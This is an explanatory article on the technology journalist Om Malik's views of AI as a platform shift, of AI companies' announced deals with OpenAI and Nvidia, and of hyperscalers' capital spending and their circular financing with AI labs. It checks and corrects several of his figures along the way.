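# Om Malik on AI hype, business models and the economics of the AI industry

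## Om Malik and his belief that AI is a real platform shift

Om Malik (1966–2026) was a technology journalist and venture investor in San Francisco. He founded the news site GigaOM, and in his last years he wrote about artificial intelligence on his personal blog, On my Om. He believed AI was a platform shift like the web, mobile phones and the cloud, meaning a change in the basic technology on which developers build most software and services. He also distrusted much of what AI companies told the public about their products, their finances and the dangers of their work. For both views, he drew on three decades of reporting on chips and networks, through two booms that ended in crashes.

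### Career and interests

Malik grew up in Delhi, earned a degree in chemistry and moved to New York in the early 1990s. He first covered microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances, for the news service Quick Nikkei News, then moved on to memory, processors and eventually networks, as he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with Om Malik About Tech’s History and Future*, a January 2024 conversation with the analyst Ben Thompson. He reported for Forbes.com in the dot-com years, then for the magazines Red Herring and Business 2.0, and wrote *Broadbandits*, a book on the scandals of the telecom boom. He started GigaOM in 2001 as a one-person blog. With seed money from the venture firm True Ventures, it became a media and research company, which closed in March 2015.

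By then Malik had become an investor. He joined True Ventures as a part-time venture partner in 2008, after a heart attack, and became a full partner in 2014. According to True Ventures, he moved to partner emeritus in 2020. In October 2024 he and Fred Vogelstein, a former colleague at Time Inc., started *Crazy Stupid Tech*, a weekly newsletter about inventions they thought the press neglected. Malik died at Stanford Hospital on 24 June 2026, according to his family's notice on On my Om, *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026). His friend Gruber (2026) reported in *Om* that Malik had been in intensive care since mid-April, which means he published his essays on memory and networks from a hospital bed.

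Malik may have stood to gain from an AI boom, because partners in venture firms usually keep a share of the profits on funds from their time there, and True Ventures had a large stake in AI. The firm reported that it had backed more than 60 AI companies and that 75% of its new investments in the last quarter of 2024 were "AI-native". Malik was open about ending his life as a professional journalist when he joined True full time. His About page lists his board seats and past investments, which include no AI labs. The list covers start-ups, so it doesn't show whether he owned shares in the big listed technology companies he wrote about.

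Malik disclosed his interests inconsistently. In a February 2026 essay he cited System, a data and machine-learning company, as an example of AI done well, and called its founder, Adam Bly, a friend. He did not mention that he was an observer on System's board, though his About page lists the seat. Three months later he told readers that he had invested in many "industrial intelligence" companies, and added that most of them preferred press releases to action. His interests mostly favoured the claim that AI is real, so that claim needs evidence beyond his word. They give less reason to discount his criticism of particular AI labs.

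Malik wrote for readers who knew the industry's terms. An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centers; he counted Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Capex, or capital expenditure, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. He put the four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 at roughly $700 billion, nearly double the year before. A 10-Q is the quarterly financial report that a US public company files with the securities regulator. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

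### What the earlier booms taught him

Malik told Stratechery that the worst thing he ever wrote was a Forbes.com piece mocking the venture capitalist John Doerr, who had described the internet as a historic opportunity to create wealth. Malik had since apologized to Doerr every time they met. He did not deny that the 1990s had crooks and penny stocks, but he argued that a reporter who looked only at those missed Amazon, eBay and Google. He said the hard part of writing about technology was imagining where it could go.

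Malik drew a more specific lesson from the telecom crash, which he had covered more closely. Investors lost fortunes on fiber-optic cable that nobody was using, and Google later bought that "dark" fiber cheaply and built its network on it. At home, Malik had noticed that each faster connection led him to use the internet more. He concluded that new bandwidth leads to new kinds of applications, much as faster Intel processors had once done for Windows.

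Malik therefore compared 2023 to 2003, when social software, open source and always-on connections were converging into what became Web 2.0. Now AI chips, better networks and freely available models were converging, and he said he had not been so excited in twenty years. He was far less sure which companies would win. None had yet become a platform the way Facebook, Google or Apple had, and he doubted that OpenAI would look as central in ten years. He expected job losses among X-ray technicians, marketing copywriters and call-center workers in India, and said he did not know what would replace that work.

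Malik's argument draws on the history of two survivors, Amazon and Google, so it shows that a bubble can hide a real shift but not how to recognize one at the time. Excitement is a poor test, since in the same hour Malik was just as enthusiastic about Apple's Vision Pro headset, which he called the TV of the future. His better test was to look at chips. He said Google's spending on its own AI processors had signalled the turn to AI years before the public noticed. His 2026 essays look at networks and memory in the same way, and add what he had seen of AI in ordinary work.

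### AI in ordinary work

Malik disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and from 2016 preferred "augmented intelligence", meaning software that helps people handle more information than they can unaided. He began by using AI for chores. In *How “AI” is helping my writing process* (2024), he described turning an hour-long interview into publishable copy. A transcription service used to take a day and charge about $150, and he then spent three days editing. With MacWhisper, a $10 program that transcribes speech on the user's computer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus to clean up the text, he was ready to edit by hand in two to three hours. A reader objected that this was pattern recognition comparable to a spelling checker. Malik replied that Claude also joined broken sentences and kept the speakers separate, and that it was far better than Microsoft Word's helpers.

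Malik made his fullest case that AI is a real platform shift in *How AI Goes to Work* (February 2026), after an hour with Claude for Excel, a version of Anthropic's model that works inside the spreadsheet program. He had given it a year of card and bank records and asked for a spending plan. The result was imperfect but good enough to act on. He was struck that he had stopped composing prompts and was simply working. He saw the same change in photo editing, where Photoshop and Topaz, an image-enhancing program, now did in a few clicks what had taken him hours five years earlier. He carried one fixed lens because software could enlarge a cropped picture.

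From this he drew a general account of how the shift would arrive. Companies once bought packaged software and paid developers to adapt it, then later rented a separate online tool for every function. AI, he argued, would fit the software to each person's way of working, inside programs people already had, and he renamed the idea "embedded intelligence". He also argued that people ask an existential question about every new technology, then one about knowledge, then a practical one. With Uber, they first asked whether to get into a stranger's car, then whether the service was better than a taxi, and eventually they just ordered the ride. He thought this process took about seven years and that AI was approaching the last stage. If so, it mattered little whose model led by a few points, since each lead was short-lived.

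These are one man's reports, and Malik said he was no spreadsheet expert, so he was poorly placed to catch mistakes in a financial model. His reports are good evidence that AI had become useful to a non-programmer, but weak evidence about the economy. He also saw that young workers had learned by doing the grunt work that software was taking over, and he had no answer to how they would learn without it.

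The product that excited Malik most was OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent. It carries out tasks such as clearing an inbox or making reservations, using whichever AI model its owner connects. In *Lobster Boil* (March 2026), he compared it to his first encounter with WordPress, the free publishing software that let people without technical skill or money run a website. WordPress had given those people a voice, and he thought OpenClaw could help give them the power to get things done. He cited nearly a thousand people, including retirees and students, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed. He conceded that OpenClaw was insecure and not ready for general use, and that a bad agent could do far more damage than a bad WordPress plug-in. The queue is evidence of demand, but Malik gave no figures on how many people kept using OpenClaw.

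### Why large-memory Macs were scarce

OpenClaw affected the availability of Macs. Malik (2026) reported in *Memory Is the Machine* that in late April 2026 a Mac mini with 64 gigabytes of memory took sixteen to eighteen weeks to ship and a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes took four to five months. Apple had withdrawn the 512-gigabyte Studio.

His explanation starts with how a language model produces text. The model consists of numbers called parameters, and the chip must read all of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The maximum speed is therefore the rate at which memory can deliver data, divided by the size of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes. A top M5 Max chip moves 614 gigabytes a second, which allows about seventeen tokens a second, a conversational pace. At 100 gigabytes a second, the same model produces fewer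 than three. The processor spends most of its time waiting for data. This limit applies most strictly to models that use every parameter for every token. Many recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they run faster than their size suggests.

Apple happened to be well placed because its processors, since the M1 chip of 2020, have shared one fast pool of memory. Rival designs kept separate memory for the graphics chip and lost time moving data across. Malik thought this put Apple four or five years ahead in running AI on personal machines, though he found Apple's own AI features childish. People mostly ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many of the best came from Chinese labs that export controls had pushed towards efficiency. Malik used Typeahead, a small app that completed his sentences with models from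 Alibaba and Google on a three-year-old laptop.

The shortage is mixed evidence of a platform shift. Malik gave two further causes for it: the AI boom had made memory scarce worldwide, and Apple was saving its supply for laptops, which earn it more. A MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory shipped in ten to fifteen days, so the long waits for desktops partly reflect Apple's choices about what to build. The basic $599 Mac mini had also sold out, even though it is poorly suited to running large local models. That is better explained by people buying a cheap, separate computer to host an agent, which supports Malik's report of demand for OpenClaw more than his thesis about memory.

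### Traffic and the "Internet of AI"

Malik had followed network traffic for most of his career, and he looked there for signs of the AI shift but at first found none. Average home upload use was growing 21.7% a year, more than twice as fast as downloads and enough to double in about three and a half years. He had assumed that AI would speed this up, with household agents, cameras and cars constantly connected to distant models. In *Say Hello to the Internet of AI* (4 May 2026), he admitted that much of this was still "wishful thinking". He cited the analyst Dean Bubley, who expected agents to add little traffic on the lines to homes and offices. Malik also warned that forecasts from the equipment maker Cisco were hard to separate from hype.

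Malik found the change in the networks inside and between data centers. Training a large model requires tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) to work in step and exchange data in long, heavy bursts. The standard data-center network, the "fat tree", links machines through a hierarchy whose connections widen towards the top. Its designers had assumed more predictable traffic, and the hyperscalers were replacing it. Amazon reported that its new layout needed 9% to 45% fewer switches for the same performance. Long-haul and metropolitan connections in Memphis, a city with cheap power and land, grew from 0.3 to 13.2 terabits in a year. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year to connect its AI sites. Malik wrote that the four hyperscalers controlled about 71% of undersea cable capacity, compared with less than a tenth of usage before 2012. The same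 essay cites forecasts that they would reach 60% to 65% on key routes by 2027, so the two figures must measure different things, but he did not reconcile them.

Malik thought the scale of this building outweighed the sceptics' doubts. It shows that the companies with the best view of demand were rebuilding their networks around AI, but it cannot show that there will be enough paying customers to fill those networks. Malik himself had written a book about an industry that laid fiber before it had the customers to use it. Some of his numbers also came from companies that sell network infrastructure, such as the fiber company Zayo and the equipment maker Nokia.

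Nine days later, Malik made a stronger claim about AI in the home. In *AI is the New Netflix* (2026), he wrote that AI was becoming broadband's next "killer app", the use that makes people want a better connection. His new evidence was that cloud synchronization made up 15% to 16% of the upload traffic that the research firm OpenVault could classify. But that category combines AI with ordinary file copying, and he gave no separate figure for AI. He ran OpenClaw at home and expected others to follow, as they had when he gave up cable television early. He acknowledged that agents running constantly on household devices had not fully arrived.

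Malik saw AI as a smaller break than the phrase "platform shift" may suggest. *How AI Is Changing the Network(s)* (2026) places AI on a continuum with the early internet, the cloud, mobile and machine learning, each of which had strained the network and enlarged it. The cloud had moved the servers and increased network capacity, but people's devices still sent requests to distant machines, and in *AI in Everything, Everywhere*, Malik (2026) expected AI to change the network incrementally too. The scale was new, as was the amount of capital a company needed to compete.

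That led him to bet that the hyperscalers would profit from AI. He compared them to the owners of American railroads in the nineteenth century, who made their money from the track and the land around it and charged everyone who needed to use them. The hyperscalers owned the cables and had the customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already depended on them for computing. They were also designing their own chips to avoid the prices charged by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Malik thought Nvidia was less likely to do well over the long run. He also dismissed the telephone companies' plan to run models at thousands of small sites near users as an old idea with a new label. He made an exception for robots and self-driving vehicles, which cannot wait for a response from a distant data center.

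## Marketing claims, AI startups and OpenAI's announcements

Malik trusted AI technology more than the sums its makers announced. He called the AI industry an "announcement economy", meaning that investors and journalists treated promised deals as if they were complete. His main example was OpenAI, but he also checked start-ups' claims and some stories hostile to AI in much the same way, by going back to the original wording and doing some arithmetic.

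### The Nvidia letter

Malik (2026) began his 2 February essay on OpenAI and the announcement economy with a deal that OpenAI and Nvidia had presented in September 2025 as a $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it the largest computing project in history. Four months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had never got past an early stage and that Huang had been telling associates for months that nothing was binding.

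Malik complained that anyone could have known this on the first day. The companies had announced only a letter of intent. In the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as OpenAI deploys at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The first systems were not due until the second half of 2026.

Nvidia's share price moved long before that. In Malik's account, a company announces an enormous number, which makes headlines because news now rewards speed over accuracy. Analysts talk up the partnership, partly to get themselves into the media, and podcasts and social media repeat it. Investors picture the future revenue and buy, so the company benefits before anyone learns whether the deal will close. Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on the news, adding roughly $170 billion to its market value and taking it towards $4.5 trillion. The gain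 was well above the most that Nvidia had said it might invest.

This shows that the announcement moved the price, but not that investors were fooled. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by New Street Research that OpenAI would spend $35 on Nvidia's chips for every $10 Nvidia invested. On that estimate, the full deal would bring Nvidia $350 billion in sales, so an investor who thought it had a fair chance of happening had a reason to pay more for the shares. Malik's case would have been stronger if he had shown that Nvidia's shares lost the gain once the Journal's story appeared, but he gave no figure for that. He thought the reaction to the story was as overdone as the original excitement.

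OpenAI had no public share price to lift, but Malik wrote that it was racing to list its shares by the end of 2026 and that every large figure helped its pitch to investors. He pointed to Stargate, the $500 billion data-center project that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had unveiled beside the US president. He called the capital actually committed to it "far murkier" but gave no figure. He put OpenAI's announced commitments at $1.4 trillion, more than a hundred times its revenue. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares many years of planned spending with one year of revenue.

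The phrase caught on but lost some precision. *Announcement Economy*, in the glossary of the podcast ADI Pod, credits Malik with the term and gives the example of a $500 billion infrastructure project that turns out to be a non-binding memorandum. This example combines two announcements that Malik had kept separate, Stargate's $500 billion and Nvidia's memorandum.

### Are the announcements ordinary planning?

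OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had offered a defence two weeks before Malik's essay. "Securing world-class compute requires commitments made years in advance," she wrote in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI’s 2026 ‘focus’ is ‘practical adoption’* (Peters, 2026). She conceded that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls behind. She said OpenAI managed this by working through partners instead of owning the equipment, and by writing flexibility into its contracts. On this view, a large conditional figure reflects sensible planning, because when chips and power are scarce, a buyer lines up more than it is certain to need and later drops the excess.

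The Nvidia letter partly fits this defence. Nvidia disclosed that its money was tied to each stage of building. At the time, the analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described OpenAI's plans as an ambition to spend as much as any hyperscaler. He noted that 10 gigawatts of data centers could cost $500 billion to $600 billion, while Microsoft would probably spend $100 billion in the whole of 2025. Around the start of February 2026, Huang told reporters that Nvidia would still join OpenAI's next funding round, with "probably the largest investment we've ever made". Asked whether that would exceed $100 billion, he answered, "no, no, nothing like that".

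The timing fits Friar's argument much less well. If computing power is so scarce that a company must secure it years ahead, both sides had good reason to turn the letter into a contract quickly, since a non-binding letter reserves no chips. Yet by the Journal's account they had barely negotiated in four months. Friar's argument explains why OpenAI signs contracts early, but not why two companies would publicize a figure of $100 billion before they had a contract. Malik was right about that figure. Whether OpenAI would get its 10 gigawatts is a separate question, since it had other suppliers, including Oracle, with which it had announced a five-year, $300 billion deal.

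In *AI Can’t Cost This Much (Predictions 2026, #8)*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) also expected much of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion to stay unspent, but on the more optimistic grounds that the cost of delivering AI would fall significantly during 2026. He admitted that he was relying on historical resemblance, not quantitative analysis. His argument shows why these announcements will be hard to judge later. If OpenAI spends far less than it announced, the promises may have been hollow, or computing may have become cheaper.

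### OpenAI as a company

Malik had doubts about OpenAI before its trillion-dollar totals. In November 2023, its board abruptly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within about a day, Malik wrote that the affair had exposed a "massive and obvious foundational risk" in placing every bet on one entity, a passage the software developer Manton Reece quoted on his blog. Altman was back within a week, but the warning still held because it concerned how much of the AI field depended on a company that its own board could throw into confusion overnight.

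By 2026 Malik thought that Nvidia, as a supplier, was similarly dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI was reputedly one of Nvidia's largest customers, so Nvidia's sales would suffer if OpenAI fell behind. He thought this explained why Huang kept backing OpenAI in public. A week after the September deal, Fortune (2025) had reported Huang's prediction that OpenAI would very likely be the next "multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company". The Journal reported that Huang privately criticized OpenAI's approach to business as undisciplined.

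Malik gave more weight to the private remarks. He reasoned that Huang knew better than any outsider which labs were run well, because Nvidia had committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025 and also saw the progress of many Chinese AI companies. He called the criticism a "pretty strong condemnation" of OpenAI. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on one newspaper's account of private conversations, and an investor still negotiating the size of a stake may have his own reasons to complain.

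In his newsletter of 5 April 2026, *What To Read This Weekend*, Malik wrote that OpenAI was "engineering its IPO narrative" through circular financing, in which an investor's money returns to the investor as sales revenue, and through exchange-traded funds aimed at ordinary savers. This was a stronger charge than he had made in February, when he showed that big announcements suited a company preparing to go public, but not that the company had designed its deals to produce publicity. The same week, he wrote about OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a young media company, and argued that readers had to go back more than a century to understand it. By early May, Malik thought OpenAI was making news "for all the wrong reasons".

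### Start-ups

When he wrote about start-ups, Malik mostly asked whether their products worked as advertised. His best-known comment on the subject is a quotation from the entrepreneur Hiten Shah, in the May 2024 post *AI slop is the new spam*. Shah held that most AI products of early 2024 had not found a real market because they were so easy to build. Many were "wrappers", thin programs that pass a user's request to another company's model. "Product marketing is far ahead of product value in most cases," Shah wrote. Malik printed this without comment among other short items, so it shows little more than that he found it worth repeating.

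Malik's own reporting was more mixed. In October 2024, for the newsletter he ran with Vogelstein, he met the founders of Humane, which made the AI Pin. They had pitched the screenless device, which clips to clothing, as an escape from the phone. Reviewers complained of poor battery life, overheating and slow responses. Malik wrote that the pin fell far short of what was promised, and thought its worst failing was the lack of a compelling use. He still let the founders explain their next plan, which was to interest other companies in Humane's operating system.

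Three months later, Malik wrote in his and Vogelstein's newsletter about Cursor, a program that helps people write software with AI. Cursor sent much of its work to other companies' models, so it came close to Shah's description of a wrapper. Malik used it constantly, to learn how software worked rather than to build products, and compared this to reading the source code of web pages in the 1990s. He also reported that Cursor had reached nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue since its start in 2023. Such a product could evidently sell, and Malik did not fault it for relying on other companies' models.

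He was more critical of numbers presented without context. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek upset the industry by reporting that it had trained a leading model for about $6 million, 3% to 5% of what American companies spent. Malik pointed out that this covered only the final training run. DeepSeek had used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips at about $30,000 each, which comes to just over $61 million. The two figures measure different things, since the chips can be reused for other models, but his correction was sound because a newcomer could not have done the same for $6 million. He observed that the smaller figure still had "the right impact." Only days after the Stargate announcement, it made people question whether AI needed giant data centers.

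In February 2026 Malik did a similar calculation for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, working out how many cars in how many cities it would need to justify its latest valuation. Evans (2026) called the calculation useful. That spring Malik complained about the press releases of "industrial intelligence" companies. He was still making Shah's point two years later, but now about one group of companies, while praising tools he used every day.

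### The comparison with 1999

On 21 November 2025, *Crazy Stupid Tech* published "Boom, bubble, bust, boom. Why should AI be different?" Vogelstein wrote the essay, though in places he also spoke for Malik. Both had covered the internet bubble, and he wrote that conversations about AI felt to both of them exactly like those of 1999. He called AI arguably the biggest technology mania any of them had witnessed. Part of his evidence was that investors in 1999 liked to say one internet year was worth seven ordinary years, and now claimed that AI moved several times faster than that. By Vogelstein's arithmetic, this made one year equal to 35 in the mid-1990s.

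This is testimony about mood from people who knew one earlier bubble very well. It also differs from what Malik wrote and said under his own name. In January 2024, he drew a comparison with 2003, after the crash, rather than 1999, the last full year before it. In his February 2026 essay, he mentioned a "mega hype cycle" and his experience of several bubbles, but did not call AI a bubble. Vogelstein did so outright. Others had expressed similar concerns by then. Fortune had reported in September that Altman thought too much money was going into unproven AI ventures, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had compared the building of data centers to past bubbles.

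Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, found Vogelstein's essay sobering and did not dispute its diagnosis. But in *A.I. Mania Looks and Feels Bigger Than the .Com Bubble*, he criticized Vogelstein for never mentioning layoffs or jobs, though a crash would hurt people far outside the industry. He made the same complaint about several of the articles that the essay linked to, some of which treated a bubble as merely a sign that somebody was building something new. His criticism also applies to Malik's February essay, in which Malik worried about misled readers but did not mention workers. Malik had talked about job losses elsewhere, but he meant jobs that would be lost if AI succeeded.

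A year after the essay, economists and analysts had not settled the question. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, reported in November that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared, but he declined to say whether AI was a bubble. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, drew on Gildea's study of some 200 booms that had required heavy physical building, three in four of which had ended in a bust. In those busts, companies had built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies had so far not done. Warren and Gildea estimated that revenue from AI infrastructure covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service. But to cover the cost of the data centers that companies had committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year,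 and buyers could still cut orders for undelivered chips. The uncertainty therefore lies mostly in promised capacity, which Malik had told readers to treat with caution.

### Stories against AI

Malik took seriously Huang's claim in March 2026 that Nvidia's revenue would quadruple to more than a trillion dollars. In the newsletter of 22 March, *What To Read This Weekend*, he allowed that one could dismiss it as bluster, but argued that anyone who expected AI to become the new way of dealing with information, as he did, had to give it some thought. He was annoyed that reporters had not asked why Huang expected such growth. Malik applied a looser standard here than he had to the letter of intent, starting from his own belief in AI rather than from a document.

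Malik was stricter with a story that was unfavorable to AI. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, had told Axios that for his team the cost of computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees". The remark spread across news sites and social media in the spring of 2026, and many people took it as proof that AI was more expensive than the workers it was meant to replace. Rogelberg, in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’*, cited it alongside Meta's plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and presented it as a sign that AI was not yet saving companies money on labor.

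In "With AI, Headline isn't the story", Malik replied that readers should look at what Catanzaro's team does. The team does advanced research to build advanced models on advanced chips, so its computing bill was bound to exceed its payroll. Most companies pay to use models that someone else has trained rather than building frontier AI, and their costs depend on how much they use those models. Malik was right that readers can't infer those companies' costs from the quotation. AI may still cost them more than staff, but checking would require comparing their AI bills with their payrolls.

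## Capital spending and the circular flow of AI money

Malik told readers they would learn more from the footnotes of a 10-Q than from any press release, and he demonstrated this in two essays. *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026), dated 30 April, examined what Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet planned to spend. *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), dated 1 May, traced the money moving between Microsoft and OpenAI. He still believed in the platform shift, but it bothered him how much of the industry's revenue and profit seemed to come from a few companies paying, and investing in, one another.

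### The spending plans

All four companies had just reported earnings. Three raised their capex plans for 2026, Amazon kept to the $200 billion it had announced in February, and the total came to roughly $700 billion. Part of the increase was inflation: Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its plan to dearer components. Malik gave these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Growth, according to Malik |
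|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 72 | 125–145 | 85% |
| Microsoft | about 118 | about 190 | 61% |
| Alphabet | 91 | 180–190 | 102% |
| Amazon | 88 | about 200 | 60% |

The Amazon row is wrong. A rise from $88 billion to $200 billion would be 127%, while a 60% rise to $200 billion implies about $125 billion in 2025. Elsewhere in the essay, Malik put Amazon's capex at $147 billion for the twelve months to March 2026 and $44 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up from about $25 billion a year earlier. Subtracting the 2026 quarter and adding the 2025 one gives about $128 billion for calendar 2025. On that figure, the four companies planned to raise their spending by a little over 70%, less than Malik's "nearly double".

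The $190 billion in the Microsoft row cannot be for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, when the company spent more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026). The figure looks doubtful for calendar 2026 too. Microsoft spent about $31 billion in the March quarter and $41 billion in the June quarter, and it expected to spend just over $50 billion in the September quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). To reach $190 billion, it would need to spend nearly $70 billion in the December quarter. Malik's total probably mixes fiscal and calendar years.

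His cash figures show the strain more directly. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. Over twelve months, Amazon's fell from $26 billion to $1.2 billion because capex used up almost all of the $148 billion its operations generated. For the March quarter, Alphabet's fell 38% and Microsoft's 22%, while Meta's grew. A single quarter can mislead, though, and Microsoft's free cash flow fell only about 6%, to $67 billion, over the full year to June. Its annual accounts report $182.9 billion of cash from operations and $115.9 billion of cash spending on property and equipment.

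### Promises outside the headline figures

Capex covers only what a company has already bought or built. Malik cited an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data-center leases that had not yet begun, more than the total debt on their balance sheets. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the property, so a company can commit to fifteen years of rent on an unfinished building without showing a liability. Malik wrote that companies were deferring these leases for as long as the rules allowed, wording that makes standard accounting sound like a deliberate tactic. But he was right that anyone who looked only at capex and debt would miss them.

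Malik also found in the footnotes that Alphabet had $232.7 billion of commitments it could not cancel, and that it had received $24.1 billion worth of capital goods and construction it had not yet paid for, twice as much as a year earlier. Microsoft held $17.8 billion of receivables from helping others buy server parts and had set aside $11.5 billion under an agreement with one supplier. Malik interpreted the two sums as $29 billion spent in advance to secure scarce components. He also wrote that Meta's commitments had risen by $107 billion in ninety days, but the balances he compared were from 30 September 2025 and 31 March 2026, so either the rise took six months or he left out a quarter.

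### Short-lived chips and long-lived fiber

Malik thought the type of asset mattered more than the total spent. Microsoft put two-thirds of its capex in the March quarter into short-lived assets, mainly processors, which it would write off over three to five years. The fiber that telecom carriers laid in 1999 and 2000 had a useful life of twenty to thirty years, so the cable Google bought after the crash had many years of use left, whereas a chip that sits idle for five years is worth little.

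The short life of chips also raises their annual cost. A company that spreads the cost of $20 billion of chips over five years adds $4 billion a year to its expenses, compared with $0.8 billion for the same sum spent on fiber that lasts 25 years. AI revenue therefore has to arrive sooner than telecom revenue did, and Malik expected pressure on profit margins "almost immediately".

Rising depreciation put mild pressure on Microsoft's margins at first. Depreciation and related charges rose 31% in fiscal 2026, to $38.5 billion, and gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing products and services) fell from 68.8% to 67.9%. Operating margin, which also accounts for research, sales and administrative costs, rose from 45.6% to 46.8% because those costs grew more slowly than revenue. In July Microsoft told investors to expect lower margins the following year.

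### How the money moves between Microsoft and OpenAI

Malik's essay on the 10-Q describes a loop with four steps:

1. Microsoft invests in OpenAI. By 31 March 2026 it had paid in $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, and it held about 27% of the company.
2. OpenAI buys computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft counts those purchases as revenue of its "AI business".
4. Other investors buy into OpenAI at a higher valuation, and Microsoft records a profit on its own stake.

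The profit in the last step is an equity gain, meaning Microsoft's stake is worth more on paper but the company receives no cash. Its OpenAI investment produced a net gain of $5.9 billion over nine months, compared with a loss of $2.7 billion in the same period a year earlier. Malik wrote that "nothing is improper, even though you know something isn't right."

He described the gain as a mark-up to OpenAI's latest valuation, which is not quite accurate. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025) explained in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI* that Microsoft uses the equity method, which means it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses. Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, but in June 2026 its accounts listed all its equity and other investments at a total of only $36.3 billion.

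The gain came from dilution. Suppose an AI lab has net assets of $100 and an investor owns 30 of its 100 shares, so the investor's portion is $30. The lab then sells 20 new shares to other people at $10 each. The investor's stake drops from 30% to 25%, but the lab's net assets rise to $300, so the stake is now worth $75. The investor records a gain of $45 without buying or selling any shares.

Malik also wrote that three hyperscalers had booked enormous gains from AI labs "this quarter", but only two had. Alphabet recorded $36.8 billion of equity gains, mostly on Anthropic, and Amazon recorded $16.8 billion on Anthropic. At Microsoft (2026), OpenAI lowered net income for the March quarter by $14 million. Microsoft's large gain from OpenAI, which it reported as $7.6 billion, came in the December quarter.

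A more serious difficulty is how little new money Microsoft put into OpenAI, which is the first step in the circle. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the total it had paid in rose by about $0.2 billion, from $11.6 billion to $11.8 billion. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion. Microsoft's own cash can have supplied very little of that. The rest came from OpenAI's customers and from other investors, including Nvidia and Amazon, which also sell to OpenAI. The circle therefore includes more companies than Malik described, and some of the money in it comes from people who pay to use ChatGPT.

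### What Microsoft disclosed and what Malik inferred

Microsoft disclosed the size of its stake, the funding and the gain. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also announced that the AI business had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Microsoft did not say who the customers were, so Malik worked out who they were by subtraction.

He started with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. According to press reports, it had about 20 million paid business seats at a standard price of $30 a month each, or $7.2 billion a year. He added up to $2 billion for the programming tool GitHub Copilot and similar products, and concluded that Copilot made up at most a quarter of the $37 billion. That left $27 billion to $30 billion for Azure, where he believed OpenAI was the largest customer. The calculation assumes that every business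 pays the list price, so any discounts would shrink Copilot's share and strengthen his conclusion.

Malik had no figure for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue, so he relied on what Microsoft had not said. He argued that Microsoft would have announced it if 80% of the revenue came from a broad base of independent companies, and concluded, "The silence is the answer." This is weak evidence, since companies keep quiet about customers for many reasons, and Microsoft had not been entirely silent. Months earlier it had disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed cloud contracts, according to Windows Central. In its 10-Q, Microsoft (2026) stated that no customer supplied more than 10% of its total revenue. That limited OpenAI's contribution to $8.3 billion in the March quarter, while a quarter's worth of the AI run rate was about $9.3 billion, so OpenAI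 could still have supplied nearly nine-tenths of the AI revenue.

Three months later Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue. Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry, quoted the figure in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*. Microsoft did not update its AI total at the same time, so Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at 123% a year. That gives about $34 billion in AI revenue for the year, with OpenAI accounting for around 70%. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* stressed that this is an estimate. Dividing by the $37 billion run rate instead gives 65%.

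Malik was right that independent companies did not supply most of Microsoft's AI revenue. But if OpenAI supplied 70% and Copilot 25%, only about 5% would remain for every other company using AI on Azure, which seems too little. Bloomberg's total may be too low, or Copilot may have earned less over the whole year than Malik's spring figure suggests.

### Was Microsoft pulling back?

Malik thought Microsoft was quietly turning its dependence on OpenAI as a business partner into a simple financial holding. He pointed to the October 2025 restructuring, which by his account ended Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's models, let OpenAI sell access to them through any cloud provider, and capped the 20% of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft until 2030.

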